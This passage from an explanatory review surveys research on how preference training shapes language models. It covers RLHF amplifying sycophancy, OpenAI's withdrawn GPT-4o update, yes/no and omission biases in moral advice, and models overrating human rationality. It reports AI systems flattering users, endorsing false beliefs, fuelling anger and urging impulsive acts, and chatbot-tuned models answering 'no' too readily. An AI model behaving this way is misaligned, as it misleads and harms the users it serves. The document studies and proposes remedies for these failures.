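At λ = 1, the assistant flatters exactly as often as the annotators preferred flattery. Smaller values exaggerate that preference because the Bradley–Terry formula converts a 60% preference for flattery into a benefit of 0.41 for everyone. Under that assumption, an assistant that nearly always flatters gives people what they want. A small λ can also turn a 60% majority for a correct answer into 98% correct answers, so developers want a small λ when most annotators prefer the better answer.

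### When training makes a model more agreeable

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this calculation from two answers to every answer a model might give. They call an answer sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For a given prompt, let m_agree be the average of exp(r/λ) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m_correct the average over the answers that correct the user. At the optimum,

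odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m_agree / m_correct

Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when m_agree is larger. Shapira and colleagues add that the effect almost disappears if the starting model is so confident that the user's opinion doesn't affect its answer. The confidence has to be very high, because with the ratio of 58 from the flattery example, a model that agreed 1% of the time before training would agree 37% of the time afterwards.

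As λ shrinks, the highest-scoring answers increasingly dominate both averages. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are worded well enough to score 3. At λ = 1, training more than doubles the odds of agreeing. At λ = 0.1, it divides them by about five million, because the few corrections that score 3 now outweigh all the other answers. A few flattering answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect.

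With very weak optimisation, only the average scores of the two groups matter. Shapira and colleagues relate these averages to the labels by taking the log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the annotators correctly, this statistic has the same sign as the gap in average reward. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. If 90% of them beat any correction 70% of the time, and the remaining 10% are so absurd that they win once in 10,000 comparisons, agreeing answers win 63% overall but average 0.16 less reward. The lower average offers little protection in practice, because even at λ = 1 the trained model would drop the absurd answers and its odds of agreeing would double.

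When annotators don't follow the formula, the statistic can have the wrong sign. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two agreeing answers and two corrections. One agreeing answer beats one of the corrections 98% of the time, but agreement loses the other three match-ups. Averaging the log-odds gives agreement a lead of 0.32 because the log-odds of the 98% win are so large, but the fitted reward model scores the agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because three of the answers form a cycle in which each beats the next. Agreement wins only 48% of the comparisons when pairs are weighted by how often they occur, so here the reward model matches the simple tally better than the statistic does.

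Shapira and colleagues prove that a strong enough lean persists despite such errors. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is wrong by five percentage points on average, their proof requires the statistic to exceed 0.56. This corresponds to a lean of about 64%, so the guarantee would not cover a 60% lean.

### Reward models that favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with a user's opinion attached. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. In another version, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking if it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them. They scored these answers with three public reward models,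 all trained on human comparisons, the largest of which has about 7 billion parameters.

All three reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and favoured correcting the user on most prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt from a different language model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. An existing RLHF-trained version of this language model was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF.

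The experiment supports the link between reward and behaviour, but it doesn't show that the reward models' bias came from human labels. The researchers examined trained reward models rather than the labels used to train them, and a small reward model may score a false answer highly because it lacks the relevant facts. The instructions also produced different writing styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured an encouraging tone. They didn't control for length. Some test prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

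Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

λ × ln(m_agree / m_correct)

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the flattery example it comes to 0.41, which exactly cancels the fitted gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty yields the one closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum. The trained model agrees with false beliefs as often as it did before, so sycophancy learned earlier remains. For practical use they suggest a single penalty for all prompts.

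They have not trained a model with the correction, although they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires information from outside the choice data about which user beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. The method of Horter and colleagues, which lowers β on labels that a judge considers biased, also relies on outside information about the right answer. A model in training may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for instance by adopting the user's framing without stating the claim.

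To explain why annotators favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. An annotator may find such answers kinder, or may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the preference for agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

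### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT users who click the thumbs-up button are judging answers to their own prompts. These clicks were part of the reward used to train the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI attributes the increase in sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Besides the clicks, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

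OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how a modest change in them could matter. Suppose the main signal scores a plain answer 0.3 above a flattering one, and the click signal scores the flattering one 0.4 higher. If the click signal has half the weight of the main signal, the plain answer leads by 0.1. At λ = 0.1, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would then give the flattering one 27% of the time. If both signals have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and the model would give it 73% of the time.

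The warning signs before release were weak. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the company chose to release it. Such trials measure thumbs-up clicks, preferences between two answers and how much people use the product. They share the weakness of the training signal, since a user who rewards flattery in training will probably reward it in a trial too. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would hold back a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

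OpenAI's diagnosis of its own live product makes human feedback a likely contributor. It doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI reported no version trained without the clicks.

### Omission and "no" in moral advice

The clearest comparison of a model before and after chatbot training comes from a psychology paper, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral problems to people and to four language models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and the models responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good.

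The models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did in moral dilemmas. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was put, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

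In the last study, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the pretrained version and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what its maker and users considered good behaviour.

This comparison is good evidence that chatbot training as a whole causes the bias, at least in Llama 3.1, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels. Chatbot training also includes demonstrations and training to refuse harmful requests. A model that has learned to refuse might say "no" too readily elsewhere, even if no annotator preferred "no" in a moral dilemma. To isolate the labels' effect, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differ only in their preference labels.

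The amplification account explains omission bias better than it explains the bias towards "no". People show omission bias, so annotators could have passed on a mild version that training then enlarged. But people barely show a bias towards "no", and in surveys they are better known for the opposite habit of agreeing with whatever the question suggests. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for that habit in models and instead found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203%, depending on the model.

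### Yes and no in the models of 2026

A model may keep answering "no" because it tends to reject proposals, because it favours the word "no", or because it favours whichever option comes last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these explanations in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Each model answers whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it, with "yes" printed first in half the trials and "no" first in the other half. Other trials replace the words with neutral labels such as A and B. If a model still favours the affirmative verdict when the letters and their order vary, neither the word nor its position can explain the preference.

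The table gives each pull on a scale from −1 to 1. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no" or, for position, towards the option printed last.

| Model | Apparent yes–no bias | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Pull towards the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 (not significant) |
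| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | about −0.05 | 0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 mostly reacts to a word, while Luna has a substantial preference for affirming what the question proposes. A standard test that only reverses the question would nonetheless rank Sonnet 4.5 as the most biased and Luna among the least biased. Reasoning before answering reduced Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias by 0.70. More reasoning reduced Luna's preference for affirming from 0.42 to 0.22 but barely changed its apparent bias.

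All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one statistically significant bias. Each combination was tested for many biases without correcting for multiple tests, so a few of the smaller ones could be due to chance, but the largest could not. Newer models weren't consistently less biased than older ones.

When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, nearly all of them took a side. Two other models, acting as readers, agreed on 99.3% of the decisions. The median correlation between these decisions and the models' numerical ratings of each action was 0.87. Much of the measured bias therefore comes from forcing a judgement into a yes or no, and the free-text advice that most users see may be more consistent than the yes–no tests suggest. Huang tested only finished models, so the results can't show which stage of training produced the biases.

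*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers a wider range of biases in 45 models. The models' answers were consistent with a known human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models showed up to 39.5% less bias, and more detailed prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%. This study also measures how much bias the models show without identifying its source.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) found that most models showed no clear preference between actions in ambiguous moral scenarios, but four large commercial models with extensive preference training strongly favored one action, and usually the same one. This agreement could be an effect of human preferences, but the four models differed from the rest in many other ways, including size.

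In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a controlled experiment to test whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They did this three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in the twelve resulting models. If the biases came from the instruction data, they should be more alike in models trained on the same collection than in models with the same pretraining, and the reverse if they came from pretraining.

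Models that shared a pretrained model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. Similarity was measured with a score that runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group are much closer to one another than to outsiders. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The score for pretrained models is statistically significant but low on this scale, so the groups overlap a great deal. A finer analysis of individual scenarios gave 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, both significant.

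The table shows scores for three biases before and after each model's original fine-tuning. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human pattern. "Planted in pretraining" does not mean that the pretrained models behaved in a biased way.

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
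| Judging valid arguments by how believable they are | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments by how believable they are | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning brought out nearly all of the measurable bias. Pretraining seems to determine the direction of the bias, since most models kept the same direction on the first two biases when the researchers swapped the instruction data. This is consistent with Cheung and colleagues, who also found little bias before chatbot training.

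Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned their models by training only a small set of added weights, which might limit how much fine-tuning can change a model. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that were fully fine-tuned by other developers. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, which may explain some of what the study attributes to pretraining. The study's main limitation as evidence about human labels is that nobody compared two answers. The models learned from example answers, with no reward model and no exp(r/λ) factor to amplify a small preference.

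### Long and familiar answers

Annotators may also reward qualities that have little to do with a user's beliefs, and the best-known example is length. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had achieved on their tests. Much of RLHF's apparent benefit can therefore come from longer answers. The experiment doesn't isolate a bias in human labels, because it replaced the reward learned from those labels, and because longer answers can be more useful.

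A preference for familiar wording is a second example, and pretraining and human labels may reinforce each other in producing it. In 2025 Jiayi Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct. The answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. This comes closer to measuring a bias in the labels themselves, but familiar wording may also be clearer, in which case the annotators were right to prefer it.

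Even a slight taste for the familiar would make an assistant's answers less varied. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus α times the logarithm of its starting probability. The optimum is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/λ) × exp(quality/λ)

With α = 0.1, annotators choosing between two equally good answers pick the one that is twice as probable only 52% of the time. If four equally good answers start with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the most familiar answer's share rises to 53% at λ = 0.1, where the exponent is 2. At λ = 0.02, the exponent is 6 and that share reaches 84%, while the least familiar answer's share falls almost to zero.

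## Tests of how rational language models expect people to be

Language models also contain assumptions about how rational people are. These assumptions affect a model's answers when a developer asks it to predict what users will choose or to play the part of a user. Models learn them in training, and nobody specifies them with a formula or a value of β, so researchers have to infer them by comparing a model's predictions with what people did.

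### Predicting which gamble people will take

Many of these comparisons use gambles, because expected value gives a clear standard. Expected value is the average amount a gamble would pay over many plays. Suppose machine A pays $5 for certain, while machine B pays $10 with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise nothing. B's expected value is 0.6 × $10 = $6, so anyone who maximises expected value chooses B. Many people would choose A, which need not be a mistake, because the sure $5 can have the higher expected utility if a second $5 means less to them than the first.

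In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 problems of this kind from choices13k, a public dataset of people's choices between gambles. The three tasks were to predict one person's choice, to predict the share of people choosing each gamble, and to choose as if the model were a participant. They tested five models from 2024, but ran Claude 3 Opus only on the first task because of its cost. The table gives correlations for the first task, with models answering either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

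| Model | With the expected-value rule, at once | With the rule, after reasoning | With people's choices, at once | With people's choices, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

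People's choices correlated only 0.48 with the expected-value rule. The published errors imply that GPT-4o, after reasoning, predicted the gamble with the higher expected value on about 97% of problems, while a majority of participants seem to have chosen it on about 74%. Random mistakes can't easily explain the other 26%, because most noisily rational people who cared only about expected value would choose the gamble with the higher one, except when the two values were close or a small sample gave a chance result. Much of the difference must therefore come from attitudes to risk or errors that many people share.

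The other two tasks gave similar results. GPT-4o's own choices after reasoning correlated 0.93 with the rule, and its forecasts of the share of people making each choice correlated 0.85. Forecasting shares reduced its mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.13, because a model that names a single choice is in effect predicting that everyone will make it.

Models that answered immediately were less rational but no better at predicting people. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually used the stated probabilities as given and sometimes ignored them.

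The prompt may have encouraged the rational predictions by describing the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". Following that description literally means calculating expected values. However, GPT-4o could also predict less rational choices. When the researchers asked it to predict a monkey's choices, the correlation between its predictions and the expected-value rule fell from about 0.97 to 0.87, and the correlation between its predictions and real human choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63.

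### Inferring what people want

The reverse task comes from a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between bags of coloured candy, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular colour. Choosing a bag with one black candy over a bag with a red and a brown one is good evidence that the person likes black, while taking the only bag on offer is no evidence. In a second version, electric shocks replaced the candies.

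Liu and colleagues had each model compare all 1,081 pairs of choices and ranked the choices by how many comparisons they won. After reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with people's for candies and 0.87 for shocks. The rational benchmark assumed noisy rationality with β = 1 and used Bayes' theorem to infer utilities from a choice. For candies, its ranking correlated 0.98 with people's and 0.95 with GPT-4o's. A language model that interprets a user's choices in this way makes much the same assumption as a standard reward model. The test doesn't show which β the model assumes, though, since a range of values would probably produce a similar ranking.

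People therefore interpret others' choices as more rational than their own tend to be. Similarly, David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found in a 2006 study that people expect others' choices between gambles to be closer to risk-neutral than their own. They attribute this to people feeling their own hopes and fears about a gamble but only partly imagining someone else's. Assuming that an action serves a goal is also the simplest way to infer what someone wants, and it often works.

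Language models and people both tend to overrate how rational people are, so a simulated person who always acts sensibly can seem lifelike to a human judge. Asking people whether a simulation is realistic is therefore a poor test. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so we can't tell whether the models overrate human rationality more than people do.

### Edited text, chatbot training and mathematics

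Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn this expectation from edited text. Revision removes mistakes and fallacies from books, news articles and blog posts, so a model trained on them may see too few human errors. They did not test the idea, which would require training similar models on edited and unedited text. One reason to doubt it is that editing corrects a writer's errors but leaves in the bad decisions the writer describes, which are common in novels and newspapers.

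Chatbot training is another possible cause. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pretrained models and their chatbot versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The pretrained version's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The chatbot versions were worse at predicting how people retaliate, return favours and respond to an opponent's record.

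The result reversed for simpler decisions. Chatbot versions won about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on lotteries. In the games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, at which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium correlated 0.62 with what people did. Chatbot training seems to move predictions towards the textbook answer, which helps when people's choices are already fairly close to it. Like the comparison of Llama versions on moral dilemmas, the study can't show whether preference labels are the cause. It also scored predictions only by correlation, which doesn't penalise a model for overstating how alike people's choices will be.

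For gambles, training in mathematical reasoning seems to matter most. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices based on three pairs of gambles. The models chose for themselves rather than predicting people's choices, although the two tasks had given nearly the same result for GPT-4o. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser. The leading conversational models correlated below 0.5 with the maximiser and were slightly closer to people than the reasoning models were, but no leading model's correlation with people exceeded 0.42.

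Ge and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing versions of the same open model, since some developers release several. Versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved more like the expected-value maximiser. Neither preference optimisation nor later reinforcement learning had a consistent effect, so the researchers suspect that the difference arises earlier, when models learn from worked examples.

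They also fitted a rationality parameter, β, to the choices. On gambles with stated odds, GPT-5.1's β was 1,000 for gains, the highest value the fit allowed, and 802 for losses. For people it was 96 for gains and almost zero for losses, so they chose between losses nearly at random. When participants saw a list of past payouts instead of the odds, β was 7 for both. The exact numbers are unreliable with so few gambles, but they suggest that a single β can't describe even this one group of people.

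### Where newer models resemble people

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 16 classic psychology questions to twelve models from 2023 and 2024. Six questions tested preferences and ten tested beliefs, such as estimates of probability. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers about beliefs became more rational, while their answers about preferences became more like people's. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the rational answer to all ten belief questions and the typical human answer to five of the six preference questions.

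In one of the preference questions, the participant first gets $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. The participant then gets $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both pairs of options lead to the same final amounts, but most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classify a model as human-like if it does the same.

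They suggest that human feedback makes the models' preferences more human and that more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. They tested neither idea, and Ge and colleagues found no consistent effect of preference optimisation in the open models they studied, which is weak evidence against the first. A model's training data may also include discussions of these questions and the usual human answers. There are far too many choices13k gambles for each to be well known, which could explain why models look more human in one test than in the other.

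Results on shopping decisions are mixed for more recent models. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. Some prompts described the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was a treat. On average, the models' rate of choosing it more than doubled.

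Sun and colleagues were testing the theory that people buying a treat care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. This part of the study left out GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because it required internal probabilities that their makers do not release. The study compared the models with a theory and earlier findings, not with people answering the same questions. Responding to the context isn't necessarily irrational, since someone buying a treat may really want better jam.

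Reasoning did not reliably make models less sensitive to context in the shopping test, but it had a strong effect on gambles. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen3 model that reasoned first switched almost completely from the sure payment to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value. It showed little loss aversion and hardly distorted probabilities. However, it avoided gambles with unknown odds more than people do, and it reversed the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. Prompts that told the model to feel fear made it refuse every gamble, so asking a model to be more emotional can exaggerate how emotion affects people's choices.

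Models again tend to be closer to theory than people are when outcomes depend on what other people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects studies of strategic games and finds models fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than human players. In one such game, the winner is whoever guesses closest to a set fraction, such as two thirds, of the average guess. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of everyone else all guess zero. Models guess lower than people did in the original experiments. People also guess lower against a language model than against other people, presumably because they expect the model to reason further.

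### Digital twins

A developer might hope to correct a model's general picture of people by describing a particular person in detail. A digital twin is a language model that is given a long record of someone's answers and answers new questions as that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to over 500 questions, including tests of reasoning and bias. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

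The correlation between twins and their human counterparts averaged 0.20. Accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, barely above the 0.734 that the same model scored without personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins built on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Centaur (a model fine-tuned on human choices) did no better overall than one built on GPT-4.1.

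Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" as one of the twins' five main distortions. Twins tended to give the correct answer when their human counterparts did not know it. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of one option makes people choose that option more often. The twins showed no tendency to stick with a preselected option in a new test, but they showed a strong one in a well-known test. This supports the suspicion that models sometimes reproduce a famous result from their training data without predicting that people behave that way in general.

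High average accuracy can hide these failures. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins of this kind reached 71.7% accuracy in an earlier test, about 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. However, the twins showed only about half of the behavioural effects. In a study of personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models with low average error often stayed close to a general guess about the population. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though only for some traits.

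### Simulated raters and users

These expectations can affect training when a language model replaces people. A simulated rater compares or scores answers, and its judgements serve as labels or rewards. A simulated user writes the human side of conversations used to train an assistant. In both cases, the data reflect the model's expectations of people, even if the training formula is based on different assumptions.

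Simulated raters could do harm even if their preferences exactly matched people's. In the earlier example, 70% of users slightly prefer answer A and 30% strongly prefer answer B. Users' random errors helped the reward model rank B first, which matches its higher average utility. If simulated raters had the same preferences but made far fewer errors, the reward model would rank A first.

In other cases, a more rational rater would be better. When most people choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one, a simulated rater that isn't swayed by length gives the more useful label. Developers need different simulations for judging facts and for imitating real users.

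In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then ran 31 language models as customers on the same tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They gave complete information early and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

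They also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the rating scale and its resemblance to a human by 55%. Inflated ratings harm a reward model only if some answers are inflated more than others, for instance if the rater overlooks mistakes that would annoy a customer.

More capable models didn't reliably simulate people more realistically. On an index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. Reasoning doesn't seem to solve this either. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found that reasoning gave Qwen3 models little or no consistent advantage in simulating users and often consisted of generic justifications.

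Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, provide the most direct evidence about training. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same algorithm and the same two language models scoring the conversations, and varied only the simulated user each copy practised with. The table shows how often each trained copy beat the starting assistant, first on a benchmark of real users' requests and then in conversations with people.

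| Simulated user in training | Wins on the benchmark | Wins with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing a user throughout | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Model playing a user after a real first message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Model playing users with varied personalities | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In the test with 283 people, training the assistant with an ordinary role-playing model as the user brought no detectable benefit, while training it with the more realistic fine-tuned simulator clearly helped. The role-play had looked successful during training. Judges scored the assistant trained this way 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing model, but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing model and 82.5 with the simulator. Using a larger model for the role-play did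 not significantly improve the assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

Role-play sometimes works. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a method that trains assistants with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning, and reports that tests with real people confirmed its gains. Measures of realism also don't always match training results. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator follows the approach of an earlier model, UserLM-8B, which scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. The two studies used different models and kinds of conversation, so a simulator that resembles people in ordinary chat may poorly imitate a customer changing a flight.

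None of these experiments isolates the effect of expecting people to be too rational. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator also differed from the role-playing simulators in tone, vagueness and willingness to volunteer information, and language models supplied the rewards in every condition. A direct test would be to train matching assistants on simulated people who differ only in their biases or their β, and then compare the assistants when real people use them. No such test appears to have been published.

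## Language models trained to predict recorded human choices

A developer can train a language model on people's choices without stating any theory of rationality. The model reads a description of the options and assigns each a probability, and training lowers the loss −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the option the person chose. Over many choices, the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often people choose each option. If 60 of 100 people choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one, the ideal forecast for the long answer is 60%, whether those 60 people made a mistake, valued the extra detail or pressed a key at random.

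A reward model has to turn that split into utilities. A choice predictor skips this step, so it can represent patterns that no set of utilities allows, such as answer A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. It can also use any information in its input that improves its predictions, even information unrelated to how good the options are.

### choices13k, Psych-101 and Centaur

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, the collection of gambles used to test unadapted language models. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) report 13,006 problems and 15,153 participants in the full set. Because every problem is a choice between two gambles, the data make it easy to compare theories but provide little evidence about the rest of human behaviour.

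*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Psych-101, a much broader dataset of 160 psychology experiments, including choices13k, rewritten as text. The dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks on memory, learning, planning and gambling. Each transcript follows one participant through a whole session, with the instructions, the options, the person's choices and any feedback.

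They used this collection to train Centaur. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, kept its parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these new parameters in one pass through the data, which took about five days on a single processor. Only the words recording a person's response counted towards the loss, so the model learned to predict what participants did and not how experimenters write instructions. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz had already shown on a smaller scale that models trained on several experiments could predict choices in a new one.

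### New participants and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared its losses with those of Llama before this training and of models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A lower loss means better prediction, and a 50:50 guess between two options has a loss of 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
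|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur predicted choices better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues had such a model to compare.

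The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the task's structure. Adding a third slot machine is a bigger change, but the psychologists' model was a weak baseline there. Its parameters came from a task with two machines, and its loss of 0.98 is not far below the 1.10 that results from assigning equal probability to each of three options. The reasoning questions came from the US law school admission test, whose questions normally have five options. Assigning equal probability to each of five options gives a loss of 1.61. If all the recorded responses were choices among five options, Centaur predicted them better than Llama did, but no better than equal probabilities would.

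### What earlier choices give away

Centaur predicts a person's next choice from a description of the task and the person's earlier choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed each input separately. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models without the task description, but did worse than those models on other tasks without the earlier choices. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from regularities in the order of people's choices.

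Such regularities can be worth a lot. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A forecaster that knows only this, and gives 80% to whatever the person did last, has an average loss of

−0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.50

which is lower than the psychologists' average of 0.56 on Psych-101, although the forecaster knows nothing about the options.

Binz and colleagues had found signs of this themselves. On choices13k, Centaur's fit exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, the best fit possible if choices depend only on the problem at hand, because the model used patterns in the surrounding choices. When they had it predict each choice separately, it only matched the psychologists' models, at roughly half the ceiling.

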